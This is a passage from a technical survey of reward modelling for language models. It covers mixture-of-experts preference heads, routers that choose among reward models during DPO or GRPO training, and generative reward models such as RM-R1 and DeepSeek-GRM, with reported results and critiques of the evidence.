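High accuracy doesn't show that the experts have different roles. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept MiCRo's architecture and changed only the training loss. Their first test used preferences over answers to Reddit questions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). They trained five experts without giving the model the category labels, then checked whether its routing matched the categories.

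The ordinary mixture loss did not produce specialists, so they added three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{H(g(x))}{\log K}\right] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = -\frac{H(\bar g)}{\log K} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = \text{mean of } \mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)^2$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the router's weights. Divided by $\log K$, it is 0 when one expert has all the weight and 1 when all experts have equal weight. The sparsity penalty concentrates the weight on a few experts for each prompt. On its own, this penalty can lead the router to use the same expert for every prompt, so the balance penalty keeps $\bar g$, the average weights over a batch, even. The diversity penalty makes the experts' score gaps less correlated. The results are averages over three runs.

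| Training | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Correlation between experts | Expert purity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.59 | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.53 | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| Mixture with three penalties | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.01 | 84.8% | 5.6 |

Expert purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted prompts that belong to its main category. An expert's specialisation is its accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on the same category. In the ordinary mixture, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, and an expert was no better than the others in its main category. MiCRo's even routing is less surprising because its extra loss term encourages even weights.

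The penalties produced recognisable specialists but lowered accuracy to slightly below that of a single head. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the router, which often failed to choose the strongest expert in the two broadest categories.

Their detailed results give some reason for caution about calling the experts specialists. In the one run for which they published every expert's accuracy, the expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate in three of the four categories, including academic and professional questions. The specialisation score can rise because the other experts get worse at a category, and uncorrelated experts can't all be good general judges. Purity is also unreliable on its own, since it reached 92.0% in one ablation run even though the router sent almost everything to a single expert.

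Without the diversity penalty, sparse and balanced routing did not produce different experts either. The router chose clearly between experts, but their correlation was 0.78 and their specialisation was 0.1 points.

On 36,000 pairs from Preference-700K, 20 experts trained with the penalties had an average specialisation of 15.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary mixture. Accuracy fell by only 1 point. But in *Beyond Routing Weights*, a follow-up that also used Reddit data, Wang and colleagues found that experts trained with the same kinds of penalties were only 0.07 points more accurate than the other experts on the prompts where their routing weights were highest. Applying the penalties to each expert's contribution to the score gap, rather than its routing weight, raised the advantage to 3.2 points on the pairs where the expert contributed most.

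A developer therefore shouldn't assume that experts will specialise just because the architecture includes several. MiCRo's experts separated on RPR, where the labels contradicted one another by construction. On more ordinary data, the mixture loss did little to make them differ.

### Fifty examples of a new preference

A reward model should be easier to adapt to an unfamiliar preference when its router has distinct experts to choose from. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven RPR criteria, adapting only the router, with 50 examples per criterion. With a Llama backbone trained on Preference-700K, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the penalties and by 9.6 points without them. Even five examples raised accuracy by about 14 points.

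The starting accuracy was below 50% because the criteria often conflict with general preferences. A reward model that usually prefers sober, accurate answers will get most comparisons about humour wrong. A very simple alternative is therefore to keep the single head and reverse its choices for any criterion on which it scores below 50%. The last column below shows the result, calculated from the published accuracies. It is slightly optimistic because the calculation uses the test results to decide when to reverse.

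| Backbone and training data | Ordinary mixture | Mixture with penalties | Single head, reversed where useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Preference-700K | 43.9% → 53.5% | 46.3% → 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 8B, Preference-700K | 44.4% → 65.9% | 44.1% → 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3B, LMArena | 62.3% → 78.7% | 57.4% → 79.2% | 76.3% |

The 25.8-point gain in the first row leaves the model no better than reversing a single head would, so the benefit there may come largely from having some experts that oppose the general preference. The Qwen result is stronger evidence for combining experts because it is 5 points above the reversed head. With training data from LMArena, where users vote between chatbot answers, the penalised model gained more than the ordinary mixture but started lower, so it finished only half a point ahead.

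Wang and colleagues also simulated five users, each defined by a different weighting of ten existing reward models. The penalised model improved from 91.6% to 94.1% after 50 examples, while the ordinary mixture fell from 93.5% to 92.7%. The simulated users' preferences were all fairly close to the general preference.

The evidence from policy training is thin. The researchers used GRPO to train policies against reward models adapted to creativity or scientific rigour, and a language model compared their answers with those of a policy trained on the unadapted reward model. The policies trained on the adapted models won 53.0% of comparisons and lost 45.5% on creativity, and won 52.0% and lost 44.5% on rigour. Each test had only 200 prompts, so these 15-win differences could easily be due to chance.

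### Mixtures of DPO policies

The same mixture loss works without reward heads. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) makes each expert a policy and uses its implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training alternates between estimating how well each expert explains each label and updating the experts in proportion to those estimates. Mix-DPO uses the same expert weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO has a router that sets the weights based on the prompt and could also use information about the user.

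The Mix-DPO experiments used GPT-2, a small early language model, and movie reviews with preference labels for sentiment, informativeness or grammar. Three output heads on a shared network scored better than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but worse on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The experts barely separated, as each head's estimated responsibility for the label type it was meant to match started at 0.33 and ended between 0.31 and 0.35. MoE-DPO improved sentiment scores for both movie and book reviews, but its router had first been trained on prompts labeled with the kind of review required.

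### When disagreement justifies a personal reward

If the short bear story wins half the time in a dataset, the labels could come from two groups with firm, opposite tastes, from people who choose differently from one day to the next, or from people who have no preference but must pick an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous, one-off binary labels on a pair of answers can't distinguish these cases. So even if a mixture model with two experts fits the data, that doesn't show that two groups of people exist.

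Asking the same annotator the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from noise. In the two-group example, two random annotators disagree 50% of the time, but one annotator contradicts an earlier choice only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement, provided that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. The researchers suggest personalising when disagreement lasts, averaging the labels when it is noise, and asking for more information when many people decline to choose. They tested this rule only on synthetic data.

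A personalised reward model can do worse than a general one even when users do differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of generally good answers in which only one meets a particular user's stated needs. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model that saw no user profile, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. Four personalised methods, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored between 49% and 68%. The test may favour Gemini, which also wrote the answers. It also had only one query per user, so methods that learn from a user's history had little data to use. The rejected answers were slightly less helpful in general, so a model could beat chance without knowing anything about the user.

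Even if personalisation were accurate, developers would still have to decide which preferences a policy should follow. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If a user consistently prefers flattering falsehoods, a router may learn that preference from 50 examples. Wang and colleagues warn that adapted reward models could bypass safety constraints or reinforce addictive use. Shen and colleagues propose testing each expert on safety datasets and switching off any that gives high scores to the rejected answers. Developers can do this before the router learns to use that expert.

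## Choosing among reward models during training

Developers who want specialised reward models can use existing ones instead of training their own. Public leaderboards list dozens of models with different strengths. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) gives an example from RewardBench 2, where an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked first overall and beat the runner-up on mathematics and safety but scored lower on factuality.

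An ensemble runs every reward model on every answer. A router picks one model for each prompt or pair of answers, so the number of calls stays the same as the pool grows, but memory use still increases. When Wu and Lu timed their router with eight reward models, the models took up seven of the server's eight GPUs, which left one for the policy.

### Learning from one model's feedback

Most of this work uses online DPO, where a reward model labels pairs of the policy's answers during training. The router chooses which reward model labels them, then receives some signal of how well that choice worked. If it chooses model 2 for a pair of stories about a bear, it gets no signal of how well model 1 or model 3 would have worked.

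Choosing among reward models during training is a contextual bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The context is whatever the router, which picks the reward model, knows about the current prompt or answers. If the router always picks the model with the best record so far, it may never discover that another is better at judging stories, but continuing to try every model will produce many poor labels.

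### LASER

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, route each batch of 16 prompts to one reward model. Their context $c$ is the average of the policy's hidden states at the end of each prompt. For each reward model $k$, an algorithm called LinUCB computes

$$c^\top \theta_k + \alpha \sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$$

and the model with the highest value labels the batch. The first term predicts the feedback from past batches. The second is a bonus for models that the router has rarely tried on similar prompts. After the policy has trained on the batch, the router updates only the chosen model:

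$$A_k \leftarrow A_k + c\,c^\top, \qquad b_k \leftarrow b_k + \hat r\, c, \qquad \theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

Here $\hat r$ is the feedback, the negative of the policy's training loss, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $A_k$ starts as the identity matrix, so for a context of length 1 the bonus starts at $\alpha$. It falls to $\alpha/2$ after three uses on the same context and to $\alpha/10$ after 99.

The pool consisted of four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model scored an answer by the log-probability it gave to the text, like the implicit reward in DPO but without a reference model. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B policy, averaged over three reasoning benchmarks.

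| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean score of all four models | 73.7% |
| Random model for each batch | 74.7% |
| Model with the best RewardBench score | 74.9% |
| Best single model in hindsight | 75.1% |
| Pairs on which the four models agree most | 75.4% |
| LASER | 76.3% |

LASER also took about half as long to train as the mean-score ensemble. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, the policy trained with LASER won 56% of comparisons against one trained with the leaderboard's top-ranked reward model. The router used the Qwen model for about half of the mathematics prompts but used other models more often for creative writing.

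It is less clear that the context helped on the reasoning benchmarks. Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts, averaged 76.4%. This isn't very surprising, because the average of 16 shuffled prompts from one benchmark probably changes little from batch to batch. Each WildChat batch contained a single category of request, which gave the router more information.

Wu and Lu criticise LASER for using the same reward model for a whole batch, exploring too little, and starting with no knowledge of the models. In their experiments, LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' results make the complaints about batching and prior knowledge look less serious. A batch size of 1 worked about as well as 16, and starting with a router already trained on WildChat gave 76.2%, no better than starting with an untrained one.

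### Learning the models' strengths in advance

Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair of answers. In the initial offline stage, they ran four small reward models on about 50,000 pairs with human labels, recorded which models got each pair right, and trained a 135-million-parameter language model to predict these results. This model encodes the prompt with each answer separately, giving vectors $e$ and $e'$. A small network then turns their sum and absolute difference into one vector $h$ for the pair, so swapping the answers leaves $h$ unchanged.

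Each reward model $n$ has a learned vector $E_n$, and its predicted ability on the pair is $h^\top E_n$. Whenever model $n$ judged a pair correctly and model $m$ did not, training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two reward models instead of two answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(h^\top E_n - h^\top E_m\big)$$

A second output predicts separately whether each model is right, so pairs on which all four models agree also contribute to training.

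### One selection with Thompson sampling

During online DPO, the router represents its uncertainty about each reward model's weights as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The initial mean is the offline vector $E_n$, and every weight starts with a variance of 0.02. For each new pair, the router uses Thompson sampling, drawing weights $w_n$ from each model's distribution and picking the model with the highest $h^\top w_n$. A model with a slightly lower mean score is still picked sometimes, and more often when its weights are more uncertain.

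After the chosen model's label has produced feedback $\hat r$, its distribution changes by the usual rule for Bayesian linear regression. For a single pair, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, this is

$$\mu_n \leftarrow \mu_n + \frac{\hat r - \mu_n^\top h}{\sigma^2 + h^\top \Sigma_n h}\,\Sigma_n h, \qquad \Sigma_n \leftarrow \Big(\Sigma_n^{-1} + \frac{h h^\top}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose a pair of bear stories has the vector $h = (1, 2)$ and there are two reward models. Model A has mean weights (0.6, 0.1), so its expected score is 0.8. Model B has mean weights (0.2, 0.2), so its expected score is 0.6. Each score has a variance of 0.02 × (1 + 4) = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32, so B gets the higher draw about a third of the time. If the draws are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the router picks B. Suppose B's label then receives the maximum feedback of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, as in the experiments,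 B's expected score on this pair rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and its variance falls from 0.100 to 0.091, while A's expected score and variance stay the same.

The prior may not be on the same scale as the feedback. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between the offline scores, while the feedback always lies between 0 and 1. If a model's offline score on some kind of pair is 3, any feedback will lower it, and if it is −1, any feedback will raise it, whether or not the model's labels are right. Wu and Lu use the offline vectors unchanged.

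### Results with four reward models

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 8B policy on 20,000 prompts and compared its answers with those of the supervised model it started from. They also ran a replay test, in which the router picked a reward model for each of 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four reward models ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. They trained the policy in this test on the replayed pairs, which provided feedback for the online routers.

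| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval-2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy | Correct labels in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 58.4% | 73.5% | 84.5% |
| Best single model for each column | 61.9% | 74.5% | 87.7% |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 61.7% | 74.3% | 85.6% |
| LASER | 60.5% | 74.0% | 85.5% |
| Online stage only | 61.0% | 74.4% | 85.7% |
| Offline stage only | 61.6% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 75.7% | 88.2% |

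The ensemble weights each pair by the share of reward models that agree with the majority, unlike the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues. BayesianRouter also came first on the three other benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and MMLU. Each lead is small, but leading on all four benchmarks is some evidence of an advantage. On AlpacaEval-2, which has 805 prompts, it beat the best single model by 1.4 points, while the standard error of a win rate is about 1.7 points. On MT-Bench, it led by two prompts out of 80.

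The replay test is weaker evidence that better routing produced better policies. The offline router scored 87.9%, getting only eight more pairs right than the best single model. The published accuracies imply that a fixed rule sending each of the five categories to its best single model would have scored 89.6%. A real router wouldn't have the test labels and category names that this rule uses, but the result suggests that the offline router hadn't fully learned even the broad differences between models. Its lead was much larger on held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, where it scored 90.3% compared with 81.4% for the best single model.

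Adding the online stage brought a net gain of nine correct labels out of 2,939. The policies trained in the replay test differed by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval-2 (57.6% and 56.7%). Nine labels are unlikely to have caused that difference, so gaps of around a point in the main results could also be noise.

### What the DPO loss measures

Both LASER and BayesianRouter use the negative DPO loss as feedback. The loss measures how easily the policy fits a label, not whether the label is right. Suppose people prefer story A, but the policy already leans towards story B, with an implicit score gap of 1.5. A reward model that wrongly picks B produces a loss of 0.20, and one that correctly picks A produces 1.70. The router would learn to favour the model that made the mistake. In the first batch, the policy and the reference model are also identical, so either label gives a loss of 0.69 unless the router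 measures the loss after the update.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the loss as a sign of clear and consistent labels, and point out that a fine-tuned policy can already partly distinguish good answers from bad ones. Their argument works for random errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the best score gap for a pair as $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the recorded label favours the first answer. If 80% of people prefer story A, the best gap is 1.39 and the lowest possible average loss is 0.50. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers $q$ to 62%. This shrinks the best gap to 0.49 and raises the lowest loss to 0.66, an increase the router could detect.

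Systematic errors are harder to detect. A reward model that always picks the longer answer is consistent, so a policy can learn to predict its labels with near-zero loss. A reward model that shares the policy's mistakes will also yield a low loss. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router might spuriously favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

In the replay test, feedback without the offline stage raised labelling accuracy by only 1.2 points over random choice, leaving it 2 points below the best single model. Part of the problem is that some pairs are easier to fit than others, so a reward model can look good because it happened to get easy pairs. Wu and Lu tried a version that computes the loss under all four models' labels and rewards the chosen model if its loss is no higher than the average. Accuracy rose to 87.7%, so the policy's agreement with a label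 carries some information, but this version requires calling all four models, which routing is meant to avoid.

However, when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss with feedback based on the correct answers to the reasoning problems, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.9%. This was also worse than picking reward models at random, so the feedback may have been poor. For example, it is zero whenever both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong.

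### Routers for other training methods

Wu and Lu tested only DPO and left PPO for later. The difference matters because DPO uses only which of two answers a reward model scores higher, while PPO uses the size of the score. If one reward model gives a typical good answer a score of 2 and another gives it 40, switching between them would give some prompts far more influence than others. GRPO reduces this problem by standardising the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt, if one reward model scores the whole group.

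*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with a very different router. A language model, GPT-5 by default, reads the prompt and chooses a scoring tool from a library. If the library has no suitable tool, the model downloads a reward model from the internet or writes a program to check the answer. On a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat, this method raised a Llama 3.1 8B policy's average score from 37.8 to 41.7. Having GPT-5 score every answer raised it to 39.9 and used about five times as many GPT-5 tokens. Choosing tools at random made the policy worse on almost every test.

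The policies trained with a single reward model did much worse, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of routing. A Qwen policy trained with any of the three scalar reward models scored zero on GSM8K because it began writing its answers in another benchmark's format. The programs in RLAR's library could check the format, which the reward models evidently failed to do.

Feng and colleagues also tested selection alone, using 400 RewardBench 2 prompts and 50 existing reward models. The best single model scored 87.2%, selection by GPT-5.1 scored 90.4%, and perfect selection would have scored 93.5%. GPT-5.1 achieved about half of the possible gain, whereas Wu and Lu's small offline router achieved about 2% of the possible gain on their own pool. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.5%, perhaps because their scales were incompatible. GPT-5.1 relied partly on the models' published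 descriptions, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge can be out of date or written to mislead a router.

Another approach uses a reward model that takes little compute by default and calls a stronger judge when the model's uncertainty is high. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a pairwise model whose uncertainty grows as a pair gets further from its training data. The uncertainty formula contains the same kind of term as LinUCB's bonus. Pairs with uncertainty above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons before it chooses. Sending 24% of RewardBench pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 88.2%.

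Xu and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO, which needs only the differences between scores. Sending 18% of the comparisons to the judge raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about as many at random gave 28.5%, so choosing the right pairs added only 1.3 points. Letting the judge decide when to reason doesn't seem to save much computation. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), language models that could choose whether to reason before comparing two answers reasoned on nearly every input.

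*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to make the same kind of decision. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the best one. The router measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if all members agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. In each batch, the router sends the prompts with the highest entropy to the oracle, an expensive source of labels, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes.

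With small Llama and Qwen policies, AERO reached higher win rates than earlier methods for the same number of oracle queries, though its lead over the closest one was modest for Llama. The oracle in these experiments was a reward model, which also judged the win rates. Like any ensemble, AERO's cannot detect errors that all its members share. If they all favour the same bad answer to a prompt, that prompt never reaches the oracle, which could have corrected them.

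## Reward models that write out their judgement

Some of the routers in the previous section send difficult pairs to a language model that reasons before it chooses. A generative reward model writes all of its judgements as text, and keeps the language model's original last layer instead of replacing it with a reward head. A judgement may be a single word, or several hundred words of reasoning followed by a verdict.

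### From a prompt to a verdict

The model receives one document containing judging instructions, the user's prompt and one or more answers. The document may also state a criterion, such as clarity. The model writes its judgement token by token, and a program then reads the verdict from a fixed place in the text. The verdict can be the letter of the better answer, a score for each answer, or a yes or no.

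Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, have their model choose between two answers in four steps:

1. It classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning.
2. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself. For a chat prompt, it writes a list of criteria with percentage weights and justifies them.
3. It compares the two answers with its own solution or its criteria, quoting or paraphrasing them.
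4. It ends with the letter of the better answer.

On the problem about Maya's notebooks, the model should first work out that each child gets 4 dollars and then look for the answer that agrees. On a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. ArmoRM multiplies its weights by predicted ratings, but RM-R1's weights are only text that no program calculates with, so the verdict doesn't have to follow from them.

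DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu, Wang and colleagues, instead gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It reads all the answers together, writes the principles it will judge by, and critiques each answer before giving the scores. The same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list.

### Prompted and trained judges

Any capable chat model can do this with suitable instructions, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Most of the language models that compared policies in earlier sections were prompted judges. They need no preference data, but they are not trained to predict the preferences in question.

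The full RM-R1 training raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model's RewardBench score from 85.8 with a prompt alone to 91.4. Skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgement. On a 300-pair sample of RewardBench, the prompted reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6 on Reasoning but only 73.3 on Safety. The much smaller DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, scored 83.8 on Reasoning and 88.0 on Safety on the full benchmark.

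Training can improve a judge's choice of criteria. When Liu, Wang and colleagues prompted a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to write its own principles, its accuracy on the Chat Hard category rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. Principles written by GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that had led to a correct verdict, raised it to 68.0%. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The 68.0% is optimistic because the filter used the test labels, but it suggests that a judge can fail because it applies the wrong criteria.

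### Training on whether the verdict is correct

Preference datasets record which answer people chose and rarely contain reasoning that a judge could imitate. Reinforcement learning gets around this by treating the judge as a policy. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and training makes those with the right verdict more likely. RM-R1's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

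RM-R1 uses GRPO with seven judgements per pair, rewarding each right judgement with 1 and each wrong one with −1. If five are right and two are wrong, the average reward is 0.43, and standardising the rewards gives each right judgement a weight of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven agree, every weight is zero and the pair has no effect beyond the KL penalty. DeepSeek-GRM also uses GRPO with the same rewards. When it judges two or more answers, it earns 1 only if it scores the preferred answer higher than every other, so a tie counts as a mistake.

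Both projects begin with a supervised stage. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge a sample of the preference pairs. About a quarter of its judgements were wrong, so they gave OpenAI's o3 those pairs with the correct verdicts and had it write new justifications. This produced 8,700 examples, and reinforcement learning then used another 64,000 pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters this way. They trained a second set of models with reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

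DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage used 186,000 filtered judgements and about 1.07 million general instruction examples, and its reinforcement learning used 237,000 examples. For some judgements, Liu, Wang and colleagues revealed the preferred answer in advance. They noticed shortcuts in some of the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. RM-R1's corrected examples may have the same weakness, since o3 was also given the answer.

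Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for most of the improvement. On RewardBench, it raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding written criteria raised the score to 90.1, separating chat from reasoning prompts then raised it to 90.8, and adding the supervised stage raised it to 91.4. In DeepSeek-GRM, reinforcement learning without the supervised judgements raised the average over four test sets from 66.1 to 68.7, compared with 69.9 for the full method.

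### Comparison with scalar models

The table compares RM-R1 with two strong scalar models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors in content despite differences in style, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation.

| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
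| RM-R1 from Qwen chat model, 7B | Generative | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen chat model, 32B | Generative | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1 from reasoning model, 32B | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter models have higher averages than the 70-billion-parameter scalar model, but the 7-billion-parameter one scores lower overall than the small scalar model. RM-R1's gain from training also grew with model size, as the next section discusses. Most of the 32-billion-parameter models' advantage comes from mathematics and code. On RM-Bench, the best RM-R1 model scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with 65.6% and 56.8% for INF-ORM, while the two were almost level on safety.

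These models differ in backbone and data as well as design. Chen and colleagues also ran a closer comparison. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 pairs, once to output only the correct letter and once to write reasoning first. The version with reasoning averaged 79.2, compared with 76.6 for the other, but it also learned from text written by Claude and o3, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge.

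Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same Gemma backbone as DeepSeek-GRM and on compatible data. The PPE benchmark in the table has one part based on crowdsourced preferences and another based on answers whose correctness a program can check.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
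| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The scalar model did better on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 judgements. Its average was lower mainly because it did worse on safety. On RMB's pairs, it scored 83.0% for helpfulness, slightly above DeepSeek-GRM's 80.5%. For harmlessness, it scored 51.0%, barely better than chance, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1%.

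DeepSeek-GRM seems to be weak at judging checkable answers because it fails to solve the problems. When the researchers gave it the correct solution, its accuracy on PPE correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. This may also explain why RM-R1, which solves reasoning problems before judging them, does so well in mathematics.

### Voting over several judgements

A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time. A generative model samples its words at random, so it can judge the same answers repeatedly, and a developer can combine the results. For verdicts that are letters, the usual rule is a majority vote. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from $k$ judgements:

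$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose three judgements give story A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and story B scores of 7, 7 and 5. The first is a tie, the second favours B and the third favours A, but the totals are 21 and 19, so A wins. Summing also allows finer distinctions, because eight judgements can produce 73 different totals, while a single judgement can produce only ten. The researchers shuffle the answers before each judgement so that no answer always comes first.

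Voting corrects errors that vary from one judgement to the next. If the model is right about a pair 70% of the time, the majority of three independent judgements is right 78% of the time. If it's right only 30% of the time, because it tends to misread that kind of answer, the majority is right 22% of the time. Ensembles have the same limit when their members share errors.

The averages fit this pattern. One sampled judgement scored 67.9, eight scored 70.6 and 32 scored 71.0, so the last 24 judgements added only 0.4 points. A single judgement scored 69.9 when the model always picked its most probable next token instead of sampling, so the practical gain from using 32 judgements is 1.1 points rather than 3.1.

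Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a second reward model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement is correct. Adding up the scores from only the half of the judgements it rated highest raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 72.0 with eight judgements and 72.8 with thirty-two. The meta reward model is a scalar model with 27 billion parameters, so the best version of DeepSeek-GRM combines a scalar reward model with one that writes out its judgements.

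A developer can also spend more computation on one long judgement. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy improved as the limit rose.

### Breadth and depth of reasoning

Longer reasoning can cover more criteria or examine one criterion more closely. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these separately with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone. To create broad examples, they sampled several judgements of the same pair of answers and merged the criteria into one list without repeats. For deep examples, a language model first solved the task itself, then used its solution to judge the answers on up to three criteria. Both kinds took about the same computation to produce.

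The proposed model, Mix-GRM, learned from broad examples for preference tasks (such as open-ended chat) and deep examples for correctness tasks (such as mathematics). The supervised stage used 9,000 examples, and the reinforcement learning stage used 21,000, with rewards only for the verdict. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Reasoning in the training examples | Preference, supervised | Correctness, supervised | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
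|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Matched to the task (Mix-GRM) | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After the supervised stage, the broad and deep styles each helped on one kind of task and hurt on the other. In one example, a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the two answers was in English. The broad judgement included language among its principles and rejected the English answer, while the deep one focused on the history and preferred it. On a chemistry question, the broad judgement preferred a longer answer with the wrong reaction, while the deep one worked out the right reaction first.

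After reinforcement learning, the model trained on deep examples caught up with the broad one on preference tasks, at 71.0% each, and stayed 6 points ahead on correctness. Only the broad style then had a clear disadvantage, although Zhang and colleagues describe each style's value as strictly dependent on the task. Mix-GRM used the intended style for the task in 73% of cases before reinforcement learning and 95% afterwards, even though style was not part of the reward.

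They also retested some earlier models on the full benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model averaged 76.5, compared with 70.1 for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 65.2 for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. Mix-GRM averaged 79.4, but the same backbone trained on ordinary reasoning reached 76.9, so the reasoning style added only 2.5 points. Like RM-R1's own figures, these results show no general advantage for small generative models over scalar ones.

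### Scoring an answer against a stated criterion

A developer who wants clear answers in one application and funny ones in another would normally need two reward models, or one with several heads. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, instead write the criterion into the reward model's input. The model reads a prompt, one answer and a principle such as "clarity", and predicts Yes or No according to whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

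$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

Suppose that for story A and the principle "clarity", the model gives Yes a probability of 0.90 and No 0.10. The reward is log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. If story B gets 0.60 and 0.40, its reward is 0.41. For "avoidance of repetition", A might get 0.30 and 0.70, for a reward of −0.85, and B 0.80 and 0.20, for a reward of 1.39. B then ranks first on that principle. A reward of zero means that Yes and No are equally likely, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

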